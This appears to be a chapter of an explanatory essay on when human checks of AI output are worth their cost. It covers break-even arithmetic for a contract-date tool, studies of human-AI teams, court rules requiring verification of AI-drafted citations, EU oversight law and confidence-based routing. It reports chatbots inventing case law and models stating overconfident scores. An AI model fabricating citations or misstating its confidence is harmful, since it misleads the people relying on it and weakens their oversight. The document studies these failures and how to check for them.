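Suppose a late renewal date costs the office $390 and an early one $10, which still averages $200 if they are equally common. If all the machine's errors are late dates and all the reviewers' errors are early ones, the check pays once the machine gets 0.8% of dates wrong. If the machine's errors are all early and the reviewers' are all late, the check pays only when the machine gets more than 66% wrong. This is another reason to count late and early dates separately. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an earlier analysis of whether a person or a machine should watch for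 equipment failures, also requires separate miss and false-alarm rates for each.

This difference in losses can justify checking a very accurate machine. Suppose the calendar program sends termination notices by itself, and a wrong notice ends a contract that would cost $20,000 to replace. A reviewer can only hold a notice back. The reviewer will sometimes hold back a good one, but a day's delay costs $10 and the office can easily undo the mistake. With the same *c*, *d* and *f* as before, the check pays if more than about one notice in 6,400 is wrong.

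A low enough error rate can make a human check unnecessary even when errors are irreversible. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, withdraws an argument that such errors are too serious for this to apply, after a critic found the flaw in it. Even if a wrong publication does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong review, a sufficiently low error rate makes the expected losses equal. The harm from a deletion is also finite, and depends on backups, logs and ways of reversing it. The paper keeps an exception for organisations that insist on a person taking final responsibility, whatever the expected loss.

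The harm from an error can also depend on which answer the machine gave. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a program that uses weather and river flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. They treated missing a harmful day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction is then worth checking when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a "harmful" one only when that chance is above 33%. In the office, an entry of "no renewal clause" might deserve the same suspicion as a "safe" prediction, because nobody will look at that contract again.

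Yu and colleagues then varied the cost of a miss. When a miss cost as much as five reviews, selective checking cost slightly more than no checking. It cut the total cost by 19% when a miss cost as much as ten reviews, and by 78% when a miss cost as much as 100. Overall accuracy was 92.7% without reviewers. They calculated that reviewers would raise it only if they were right more than 93.05% of the time, which was the program's own accuracy on the days they received. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The reviewers were simulated and made errors at random, so these results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how real reviewers would behave.

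An office that does not know what a wrong date costs can find the loss at which the check breaks even by dividing *c* by *e* · *d* − (1 − *e*) · *f*. The check pays if a wrong date costs more than that. With the office's reviewers, the break-even loss is about $38 at a 10% error rate and $125 at 5%. At 1% the check cannot break even, because it introduces more errors than it corrects.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) does a similar calculation for an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen to be hard for GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Consultants without the model were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had the model and a short introduction to using it were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about 25 more wrong answers per 100, so using the model was worthwhile only if avoiding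 a wrong answer was worth less than about 47 minutes of work. The author doubts that many clients would accept that trade.

### How a less accurate person can still help

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still improve its answers if the two make mistakes on different items. Suppose the machine gets 500 of the 10,000 dates wrong and a clerk working alone gets 800 wrong. If their errors are independent, the clerk has the right date for 460 of the machine's 500 errors, and the machine has the right date for 760 of the clerk's 800. When the two dates differ, the clerk goes back to the contract and chooses between them. If the clerk chooses correctly 80% of the time, this fixes 368 of the machine's errors and replaces 152 of its correct dates with wrong ones. The number of wrong dates falls from 500 to 284.

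The result depends heavily on how often the clerk chooses correctly. At 60%, the clerk fixes 276 errors and introduces 304, which leaves the office with 528 wrong dates instead of the machine's 500. The break-even point is about 62%, and it rises if the clerk and the machine tend to make the same errors. If 400 of the machine's 500 errors are also among the clerk's 800, the clerk can fix at most 100 errors but could introduce as many as 400, and so has to choose correctly 80% of the time to break even.

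*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this overlap mathematically. In the model, a person and a machine each estimate an unknown quantity from part of a large pool of clues. Each clue is the true value plus random error. An estimate based on more clues has higher precision, meaning lower variance. The overlap λ is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has.

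Let τ₀ be the precision of what is known before anyone looks at the clues, τ_H the precision of the person's clues and τ_A that of the machine's. Amin and colleagues measure loss by the average squared error. The person's loss alone is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the machine's is 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). A person who combined the two estimates perfectly would discount the shared clues, so the machine's estimate could never make the result worse. People often treat two sources as independent when they are not, a mistake that researchers call correlation neglect. A clerk who has misread an ambiguous clause, for example, may take the machine's identical misreading as confirmation. For a person who makes this mistake, the loss with the machine's help is:

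1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

If τ₀ = 1, τ_H = 1 and τ_A = 1.2, the machine is somewhat more accurate than the person. Alone, the person has a loss of 0.50 and the machine 0.45. With an overlap of 20%, the person using the machine's estimate has a loss of 0.36, which is better than either alone. With an overlap of 70%, the loss is 0.48, which is worse than the machine alone. Adding the person makes the result worse once the overlap exceeds about 61%. A person who allowed correctly for the shared clues would have a loss of 0.44 even at 70%, so the person can still add information at that level, but correlation neglect more than cancels the benefit.

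In the model, even a poor machine helps if fewer than half of its clues overlap with the person's. If more than half overlap, a poor machine makes the person's estimates worse, because it adds little and the person counts the shared clues twice. Above a second threshold, 75% for the person in this example, the pair never beats the better of the two. Amin and colleagues conclude that as machines improve, they will eventually do better alone unless people also get better at using their output.

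A clerk who rereads the page the machine read has mostly the same information as the machine, so their overlap is high. The contract manager, who remembers a phone call about an amendment, has a clue the machine lacks. The exact thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to later research. The practical lesson for the office is to choose reviewers who have information the machine doesn't, or to give them some.

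Two weak sources can be strong together if they err independently. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. Because healthy people are far more common, a single flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If the two err independently, flags from both raise the chance to 83.1%. If they always flagged the same patients, the chance would stay at 6.5%.

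A program can also combine the two sources, so that the result does not depend on a reviewer's sense of what they share. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model that combines people's and machines' classifications of images, accounting for how each expresses confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* applies a similar model to language models and estimates the correlation between person and machine from data. To do the same, the office would need a set of contracts whose correct dates it already knew.

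### What happened when people and machines worked together

The largest body of evidence on combining people and AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) below the better of the two alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 below. It scored 0.64 above people alone, so the machines usually helped people, but an organisation interested only in the measured result would have done better to use whichever was stronger alone.

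This average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the machine, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. Adding people lowered performance by 0.54 where the machine was better. The formula can produce either result because *d* and *f* depend on how well a person can judge the machine's answers. In an interview for MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

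Two tasks from one of the pooled papers illustrate this. The machine was right 73% of the time on both, and participants saw its answer before giving their own. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine. Giving people the final decision added four errors per 100 hotel reviews and removed 17 errors per 100 birds. The machine's 27% error rate is far above the office's break-even point, but human judgment still made the hotel results worse because participants rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

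These averages may not hold in the office. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and their results varied widely. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, and few tasks resembled checking a date against a contract. Using the better of two measured scores as the benchmark also puts the combination at a slight disadvantage, since the better score is partly luck. Machines have improved greatly since 2023, so people are now probably the weaker partner in more tasks, which would make losses more common. But most of the experiments counted all errors equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

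Earlier research on alarms and warning systems examined how reliable a machine must be before it helps the person using it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) fitted a regression to the results of 20 studies and found that automation improved people's performance when it was more than about 70% reliable and worsened it below that level. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may continue to depend on a system after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. They also cite a 1987 finding that resembles Vaccaro and colleagues' result. When the automation was more reliable than the person, the two together did better than the person alone, but worse than if the person had always followed the automation.

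The 70% figure concerns whether a machine's output improves a person's work, so it cannot show whether a person's check improves the machine's output. It also comes largely from tasks in which people watched for alarms, often while doing something else. The figure matters to the office mainly if the machine is inaccurate. If a third of its dates were wrong, for example, the staff might do better to read the contracts without seeing those dates.

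A more recent study found a clear gain even though the machines were usually better than the people. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. For one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an agent picked at random. At least one of the two agents was right 77.6% of the time, so always picking the better agent would have given that score. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

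The teams seldom gave up a right answer for a wrong one from an agent (1.7% of the time), and they missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right one. They sometimes found the right answer when neither they nor the agents had it at first. Their main weakness was correlation neglect, or something close to it. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other agent was right, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. When people and agents disagreed, following the agents' confidence scores worked about as well as chance.

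Several features of the tournament favoured combining people with agents. The players were experts, and they committed to an answer before seeing the agents' answers. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and machines would have different weaknesses, so overlap was low. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which left plenty of errors for people to correct. The strongest agents were right about 80% of the time, but the rules prevented most teams from having them. An office that can buy the best machine would gain less from its reviewers than these teams gained over a randomly chosen agent.

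The tournament also tested the decision to let a machine answer unchecked. On another type of question, an agent could answer by itself, and a wrong answer could cost the team points unless the team had muted the agent. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than the best moment. The teams saw the agents' errors as they happened, whereas an office that left its dates unchecked would not see the errors in them.

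In the MIT Sloan interview, Vaccaro says organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work, and recommends randomised tests of people alone, the machine alone and the two together. The office's test already compares the first two, so it only needs another random group of contracts on which clerks check the machine's dates. If the checked dates are no more accurate than the machine's own, the office should change or drop the check before paying for 10,000 checks.

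## Where courts and laws require a person to check

The break-even calculation is for checks that an organisation is free to drop, but some courts and laws remove that choice. A court can require a lawyer to check every citation in a brief, however accurate the software that found it, and European Union (EU) law restricts some decisions about people made by a machine alone. Neither kind of rule is specifically about renewal dates, but if a dispute over one of the office's contracts went to court, the office's lawyers would have to follow the court's rules.

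### The 10th Circuit's rule

The US Court of Appeals for the 10th Circuit, which hears federal appeals from six states, has adopted the first rule by a federal appeals court on filings prepared with AI. Lawyers and people who represent themselves must certify that a person has verified all cited authorities and quotations, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). The court included the rule in its 2027 rules, which it published on 20 November 2026 and which take effect on 1 January 2027 (Tenth Circuit, *FRAP and Local Rules*).

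According to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, a US court's rules still allow filers to use AI, but before filing a person must confirm that each authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the argument. The last check takes the most work because it requires reading the decisions, while looking up a case is enough to show whether it exists.

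The court can sanction the lawyer who signed the document, the client or both, on its own initiative or at the other side's request. It can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also impose fines, make the filer pay the other side's legal costs, and start disciplinary proceedings that may end the lawyer's right to appear before it.

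Lawyers already had to check their filings. Under Rule 11, which governs filings in federal trial courts and has counterparts in many states, a lawyer's signature certifies that a filing has a basis in fact and law. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough*, an opinion piece, argues that this duty makes rules on disclosing AI use unnecessary. A lawyer who signs a junior colleague's draft is responsible for all of it, and courts don't ask which sentences the junior wrote. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a junior who invents a case also risks their own career, while only the signer is at risk when software writes the draft.

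The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* describes an earlier proposal from the appeals court in New Orleans, which would have required lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that they had reviewed all the text it produced. The court dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers raised similar objections, saying existing rules were enough. The 10th Circuit's clerk has since answered that argument, telling Reuters that the duty to check already exists but the court keeps receiving AI-assisted filings that breach it, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

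The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, issued by a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires a certificate with every filing, even if nobody used AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate, and a person must have reviewed any AI-written language for accuracy, even if someone edited it later. Connecticut's state courts extend the duty to evidence that AI produced, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that breaking the rule can end a case.

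Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would test the machine instead of each answer. It would apply the courts' reliability standard for expert testimony to AI-generated evidence, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025). It resembles the office's own accuracy test, whereas the 10th Circuit requires a check even from a lawyer whose software has never invented a case.

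### The cases behind the rule

The Tenth Circuit had dealt with several such filings before it wrote the rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), a woman without a lawyer appealed after a lower court dismissed her employment discrimination claims as too late. The Tenth Circuit upheld that decision and, as an alternative ground for ending the appeal, dismissed the appeal as a sanction for her misuse of generative AI.

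In another case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT for a 10th Circuit decision to support an argument she already had, which assumed that such a decision existed. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that ChatGPT supplied a plausible case name and a made-up argument, and that she did not look for the quotations in real decisions. The court called her conduct reckless, ordered her to pay the other side $1,000 towards its legal costs, and sent its decision to the regulators who license her.

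According to the State Bar of Michigan's summary of *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer in a federal appeal admitted using AI to draft briefs that contained inaccurate information. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal.

In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The reference seemed to have come from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a November 2026 Guardian report extracted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Someone who thinks of this as an ordinary web search may not realise that they have used AI. A duty to check every citation would therefore cover this error, which a rule limited to filings prepared with AI could miss.

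The English case was the 101st entry in a British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee. The list includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, so the number of proven cases is lower. Lee also thinks many errors are missing, because lower courts often don't publish their decisions. Most of the year's cases involved people representing themselves without legal training.

Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant, tracks court cases worldwide that involve invented citations. According to Henderson, Charlotin found fewer in 2026 than in 2025 and attributes the drop to greater awareness and better models. His count doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and it includes only errors that somebody noticed. The drop began before the 10th Circuit's rule, so a further drop in 2027 would be weak evidence that the rule works.

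### Decisions about people under EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers only personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result, so the check comes after the decision and only on request.

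The office's calendar program could come under Article 22 if it automatically ended a freelancer's contract, but not if it ended a large company's, because a company has no personal data of its own.

An organisation can avoid the restriction by giving a person a meaningful part in the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Review by a clerk who sees a termination notice without the contract, or who has no authority to stop it, would not meet this standard.

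In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a score that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The person at the lender who acted on the score did not count as a check on it. A company that supplies facts about people may therefore be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR even if its customers employ reviewers.

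Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement as high-risk, but not an ordinary contract-reading tool. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it.

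In general, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to check each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though other laws can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. The requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, so an organisation with such a system needs to check which date now applies.

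Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that both laws require "meaningful" or "effective" oversight without specifying which arrangements would provide it. They think that having a person who can only approve or stop a result satisfies neither law. To distinguish this arrangement precisely from other kinds of oversight, they borrow definitions from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute.

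### Why a signature can leave every error in place

Chiodo and colleagues treat the machine as a program that can pause and send a person a question. In computability theory, whatever answers such questions is called an oracle, so the person is the oracle here. A question is a "real query" only if the person's answer can change which results are possible. The power to stop the program does not count. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three types of human involvement by the number of real queries.

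| Type | Real queries | Example in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | A reviewer can approve the machine's date or block it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | A reviewer sees the machine's date and enters the final one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, often with no fixed limit | The machine asks which amendments are in force and whether an email counts as one, then calculates the date |

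In trivial monitoring, the machine's result depends only on its input, and the person decides whether the machine outputs it. An endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the whole problem into one question and returns the person's answer as the result. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can use each answer to decide what to do or ask next.

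These types describe what a person can change, which may be much more than they do change. A reviewer who can enter any date but always keeps the machine's has the same effect as one who can only approve it. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA case as one in which the score determined the decision in practice, although a person formally made it. Experiments also show that reviewers accept many errors they could have corrected.

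The 10th Circuit's rule at least requires a filer who finds a false citation to remove or replace it. But the certificate looks the same whether the signer spent three hours checking the citations or didn't check them at all. A filer can therefore meet the rule's formal requirement by signing, without catching any false citations, and the court will learn of this only if someone else finds the error.

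Requiring more signatures does not ensure that anyone checks a filing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed filings for a company called Lexos had violated Rule 11. The filings contained authorities that AI had fabricated and misrepresented, and nobody had checked them. When several lawyers sign a document, each can assume that another has checked it. The case cannot show how often signed filings go unchecked, because courts seldom hear about checks that succeeded.

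Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because a person who answers the machine's questions along the way learns more about how it reached its result. If the machine first asked the contract manager about later amendments, the manager might also mention one that the search had missed.

However, their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure whether more questions lead to fewer errors. They also note that people can tire of answering, and that a machine might ignore the answers. The number of questions can also be misleading. In principle, a program could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, which would make it an endpoint action. A person who could answer the 20 questions couldn't read through more than a million options.

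### Whether responsibility makes people check

Supporters of certification can reply that a signature establishes in advance who is responsible for errors, which gives that person a reason to check for them, even though signing doesn't itself find any. A lawyer who has certified the citations can't easily blame the software or a colleague if some turn out to be wrong.

The strength of this reason depends on the penalty and on the chance of getting caught. Let *q* be the chance that an error comes to light, with *c* again the cost of a check and *e* the error rate. If the check would find any error, then for a signer who cares only about the money it is worth doing when the penalty exceeds:

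*c* / (*e* · *q*)

Suppose checking a brief takes $900 of a lawyer's time, one brief in 20 contains an invented case, and the other side or the court notices 80% of them. Checking then saves the lawyer money only if the penalty exceeds $22,500. A $1,000 payment like the one Colorado Politics reported would give the lawyer little reason to check, since its expected cost is only $40 per brief. Losing the appeal, the client or a licence costs far more, so the 10th Circuit's heavier sanctions probably matter more than its fines. Many lawyers would also check because it is their professional duty, which this calculation ignores.

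Under the formula, the incentive to check also weakens as machines improve. If only one brief in 200 contained an invented case, the penalty would have to exceed $225,000. In court, opposing lawyers gain by finding a false citation, but the office has nobody in that role. If its clerks signed for each date, a check took $2 of their time, 1% of dates were wrong and one error in ten was traced to its signer, the penalty would have to exceed $2,000 per date. Rechecking a random sample of signed dates would raise *q* and might do more to make clerks careful than the signature itself.

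Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little chance to prevent the error. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver could brake or take the wheel but had no other influence on the system. The car had required no action from her for 19 minutes, and it first warned her 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as it takes a person to react. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking down for roughly the last six seconds, but she was held criminally liable and the company was not. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame like this, which allows a faulty system to stay in use.

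They also argue that the arrangements that give a person the most influence make it hardest to establish who caused an error. When a clerk has answered a dozen questions during the calculation, a wrong date could come from any of the answers or from what the machine did with them. A single decision at the end is easier to trace. A court that wants someone to be responsible for each filing therefore has good reason to ask for a signature. An office that mainly wants correct dates may do better to ask its clerks about amendments during the calculation. The office can still have one of them sign for the final date, if that clerk has the contract, enough time to read it and the authority to change the entry.

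## Choosing which answers go to a person

When no court or law requires a check on every answer, an organisation can release some answers automatically and send the others to a person. Routing is the rule that decides which answers a person checks. It saves reviewers' time only if it identifies the answers most likely to be wrong. To improve accuracy, reviewers must do better than the machine on the answers they receive.

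The break-even calculation also works for a single answer. With the office's reviewers and a loss of $200 per error, checking a date is worth the cost when the date has more than a 4.2% chance of being wrong. The office therefore needs an estimate of that chance for each of its 10,000 dates.

### What each signal can reveal

A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, because the office only has to ask for it, but it is often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models. The most accurate model did not give the most realistic confidence ratings, and several models' ratings were worse than a random baseline. The probabilities that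 a model assigns to its possible next words separate right answers from wrong ones better, but they are hard to obtain from many current models.

A confidence score reflects only the material the model had. If the search missed an amendment that changed a contract's renewal date, the model will take the old date from a clearly written clause and give it a high confidence score.

Disagreement between repeated runs is another signal that a person should check an answer. The office can run the same contract five times and count how often each date comes up. For the lease with two end dates, some runs might give 2013 and others 2014. This can expose an ambiguous document, but not a mistake that the machine makes every time.

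Using different models helps somewhat, but their errors overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and two models on 3,957 questions from tasks such as fact-checking and spotting unsafe actions by AI agents. The correlation was 0.60 between the two models' errors and 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. Two models given the same search results will also both miss an amendment that the search missed.

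The type of item can be a better guide than anything the machine reports. In the earlier example, the machine got 2% of plain contracts and 20% of amended ones wrong, so the office could send every amended contract to a person. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had 240 online workers write rules of this kind for a program that detects toxic comments. The workers chose keywords to select the comments they thought the program would classify reliably. The program's precision was higher on those comments than on all comments.

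Such a rule works only if the office knows the type without relying on the machine. If the search misses a contract's amendment, the contract looks unamended, so the rule would release its date. A list of amended contracts from the contract manager would avoid this problem.

The more a wrong date would cost, the less doubt the office can accept, although the possible loss is not evidence that the date is wrong. With the same reviewers, the break-even chance of error is 16.7% for a $20 loss, 4.2% for a $200 loss and 2.9% for a $2,000 loss. A date with a 5% chance of being wrong should therefore go to a person if the error would cost $200, but straight into the calendar if it would cost $20.

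### Calibrated confidence

The office can compare a confidence score with a break-even rate only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed share of right answers. Answers scored 90%, for example, should be right nine times in ten. The table shows an invented test on 1,000 contracts.

| Machine's confidence | Dates with this score | Right dates if calibrated | Right dates found | Observed share right |
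|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 495 | 490 | 98% |
| 97% | 300 | 291 | 282 | 94% |
| 90% | 150 | 135 | 120 | 80% |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 25 | 50% |

This machine's scores are too high at every level. An office that trusted them would release the top two groups, expecting 14 errors among 800 dates, and would get 28. The dates scored 97% are wrong 6% of the time, which is above the break-even rate of 4.2%, so they should go to a person. The office can recalibrate the machine by replacing each score with the observed share of correct dates, so that 97% becomes 94%. Doing this well requires enough contracts at each level. With only 50 dates in the bottom group, the true share could plausibly be from 36% to 64%.

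Routing needs scores that are calibrated and also rank right answers above wrong ones. If the machine gave all 1,000 dates a score of 91.7%, its overall accuracy in this test, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the office could not tell which dates to check. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

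Current models rank their answers better than chance but far from perfectly. Shi and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68 for the stated confidence of two models. They also found that better calibration did not necessarily identify more errors. This is expected because recalibration usually changes the scores but not their order.

A model's estimates of its own chances can be somewhat informative even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it expected to have at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. At that level, when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher score nearly three times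 in ten.

### Setting a threshold with expert judgments

An office can set a reliable threshold without trusting the scores if people judge enough of the answers the threshold would release. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives a method for this with a statistical guarantee. In its system, one model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and comments on it. The first model can then revise the answer.

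A candidate rule consists of a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. It releases the first answer that reaches the score within those rounds, and sends the task to an expert if none does. The organisation chooses a tolerance α, the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, and δ, the highest chance it will accept of approving a rule whose error rate exceeds α. The method then has five steps.

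1. Run pilot tasks. The organisation draws tasks at random, assigns each one a candidate minimum score at random, and runs the system until an answer passes or the rounds run out.
2. Have experts judge every answer that passes, by the standard they apply to their own work. An answer that passes in round three counts as evidence for every rule with the same minimum score and a limit of three rounds or more.
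3. Test each rule. If experts have judged *R* answers that the rule would release and found *B* of them wrong, the p-value is the chance of seeing *B* or fewer errors if the true error rate were α. In symbols, *p* = P(Binomial(*R*, α) ≤ *B*). A small p-value is evidence that the true rate is lower than α.
4. Correct for the number of rules. If an organisation tested 30 unsafe rules separately and accepted a 10% risk on each, it could approve up to three of them by luck on average. Cho and Sun give each rule a weight in advance, with all the weights adding up to 1, and test the rules in order of p-value divided by weight. A rule passes if its p-value is at most δ times its weight, divided by the total weight of the rules not yet approved. Testing stops at the first failure.
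5. Among the approved rules, choose the one that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If no rule passes, every task goes to an expert.

To approve a single rule with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, the organisation needs experts to check 59 answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, after 58 answers and 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, after 59. If the experts find one error, the organisation needs 93 answers in total.

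Testing more rules raises the number of error-free answers required. At 90% confidence, a single rule needs 45. With Cho and Sun's weights for 30 rules, a rule that allows the maximum number of rounds may need up to 88.

### Results on financial documents

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, such as how much a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales were highest. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, and a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, verified them. Accuracy rose from 54% in the first round to 89% in the tenth. Even then, 11% of answers were wrong, so releasing them all would have exceeded Cho and Sun's 5% error tolerance.

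The method automated an average of 2.50% of questions with 1,000 expert judgments and 24.17% with 5,000. In both cases, about 1.20% of released answers were wrong. The extra judgments only provided enough evidence to approve a rule, since the machine was the same throughout. In 30 repetitions with 1,000 judgments, the method approved no rule 27 times. With 5,000, it chose the same rule 29 times. That rule released an answer if the verifier gave it a perfect score within ten rounds.

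So many judgments were needed partly because most of them tested looser rules that turned out to be unsafe. Cho and Sun's figures imply that no more than about 130 in every 1,000 judgments were of answers with a perfect score. They tried only three minimum scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00), and one between 0.95 and 1.00 might have released more answers safely.

Simpler rules failed when Cho and Sun tested them on the same questions. These rules released an answer after three or five high scores in a row, without any expert judgments. With a minimum score of 0.90 or 0.95, they automated 77 to 87% of questions, but 5.7 to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. With a minimum of 1.00, they met the tolerance but automated at most 1.3% of questions.

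The 1.20% error rate is less precise than it looks, because it comes from three errors in 250 released answers. The "expert judgments" were also the test's reference answers, which the researchers had corrected with help from an AI tool. Real reviewers miss errors, and if the office's reviewers notice only 70% of wrong dates, a rule with an apparent error rate of 5% has a true rate of about 7%. The pilot therefore needs the office's most careful checking, perhaps by two people working separately.

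The number of judgments needed depends heavily on how far a rule's error rate is below the tolerance. In simulations with a 10% tolerance, reliably automating 90% of tasks took 600 judgments when the error rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this growth, even with unlimited runs of the machine. The machine's records show how often answers pass, but not how many of those answers are wrong.

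On a set of 1,676 harder questions, the method approved no rule at the 5% tolerance, even with 800 judgments. Only 1.48% of the answers released under the strictest rule were wrong, so it probably met the tolerance, but there were too few judgments to establish this. Answers that needed repeated attempts were also less reliable on these questions. With a minimum score of 0.90, 25% of them were wrong, compared with 13% of those that passed in the first round.

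An office whose reviewers already check all of the machine's dates can run such a pilot with little extra work. It should test plain and amended contracts separately, because the guarantee covers only the average error rate among released answers. A rule could meet a 5% tolerance overall and still get 20% of amended contracts wrong.

### How much effort routing saves

Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, combined models' confidence with their disagreement. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, rated 1,034 questions that a search engine asks when a query is vague. They used five-point scales and stated their confidence. The system accepted the most common rating if the models' average confidence was high and their confidence scores were close together. Otherwise it sent the question to a person. Tavakoli and Zamani set both thresholds on a 10%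 sample that people had already rated.

This cut human effort by 24 to 45%, depending on what the models were rating. If the sample is also counted as effort, the largest reduction is about 40%. Tavakoli and Zamani report that quality remained comparable to full human rating, but they simulated the reviewers with the same human ratings they used for scoring, so every reviewed item was automatically scored as correct.

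In the task with the 45% saving, 239 of the 1,034 final ratings still differed from the human ones. All 239 must have been ratings that the system accepted by itself, so about half of the ratings it accepted were wrong. Most were off by only one point, which matters less for a rating than a one-year error does for a renewal date.

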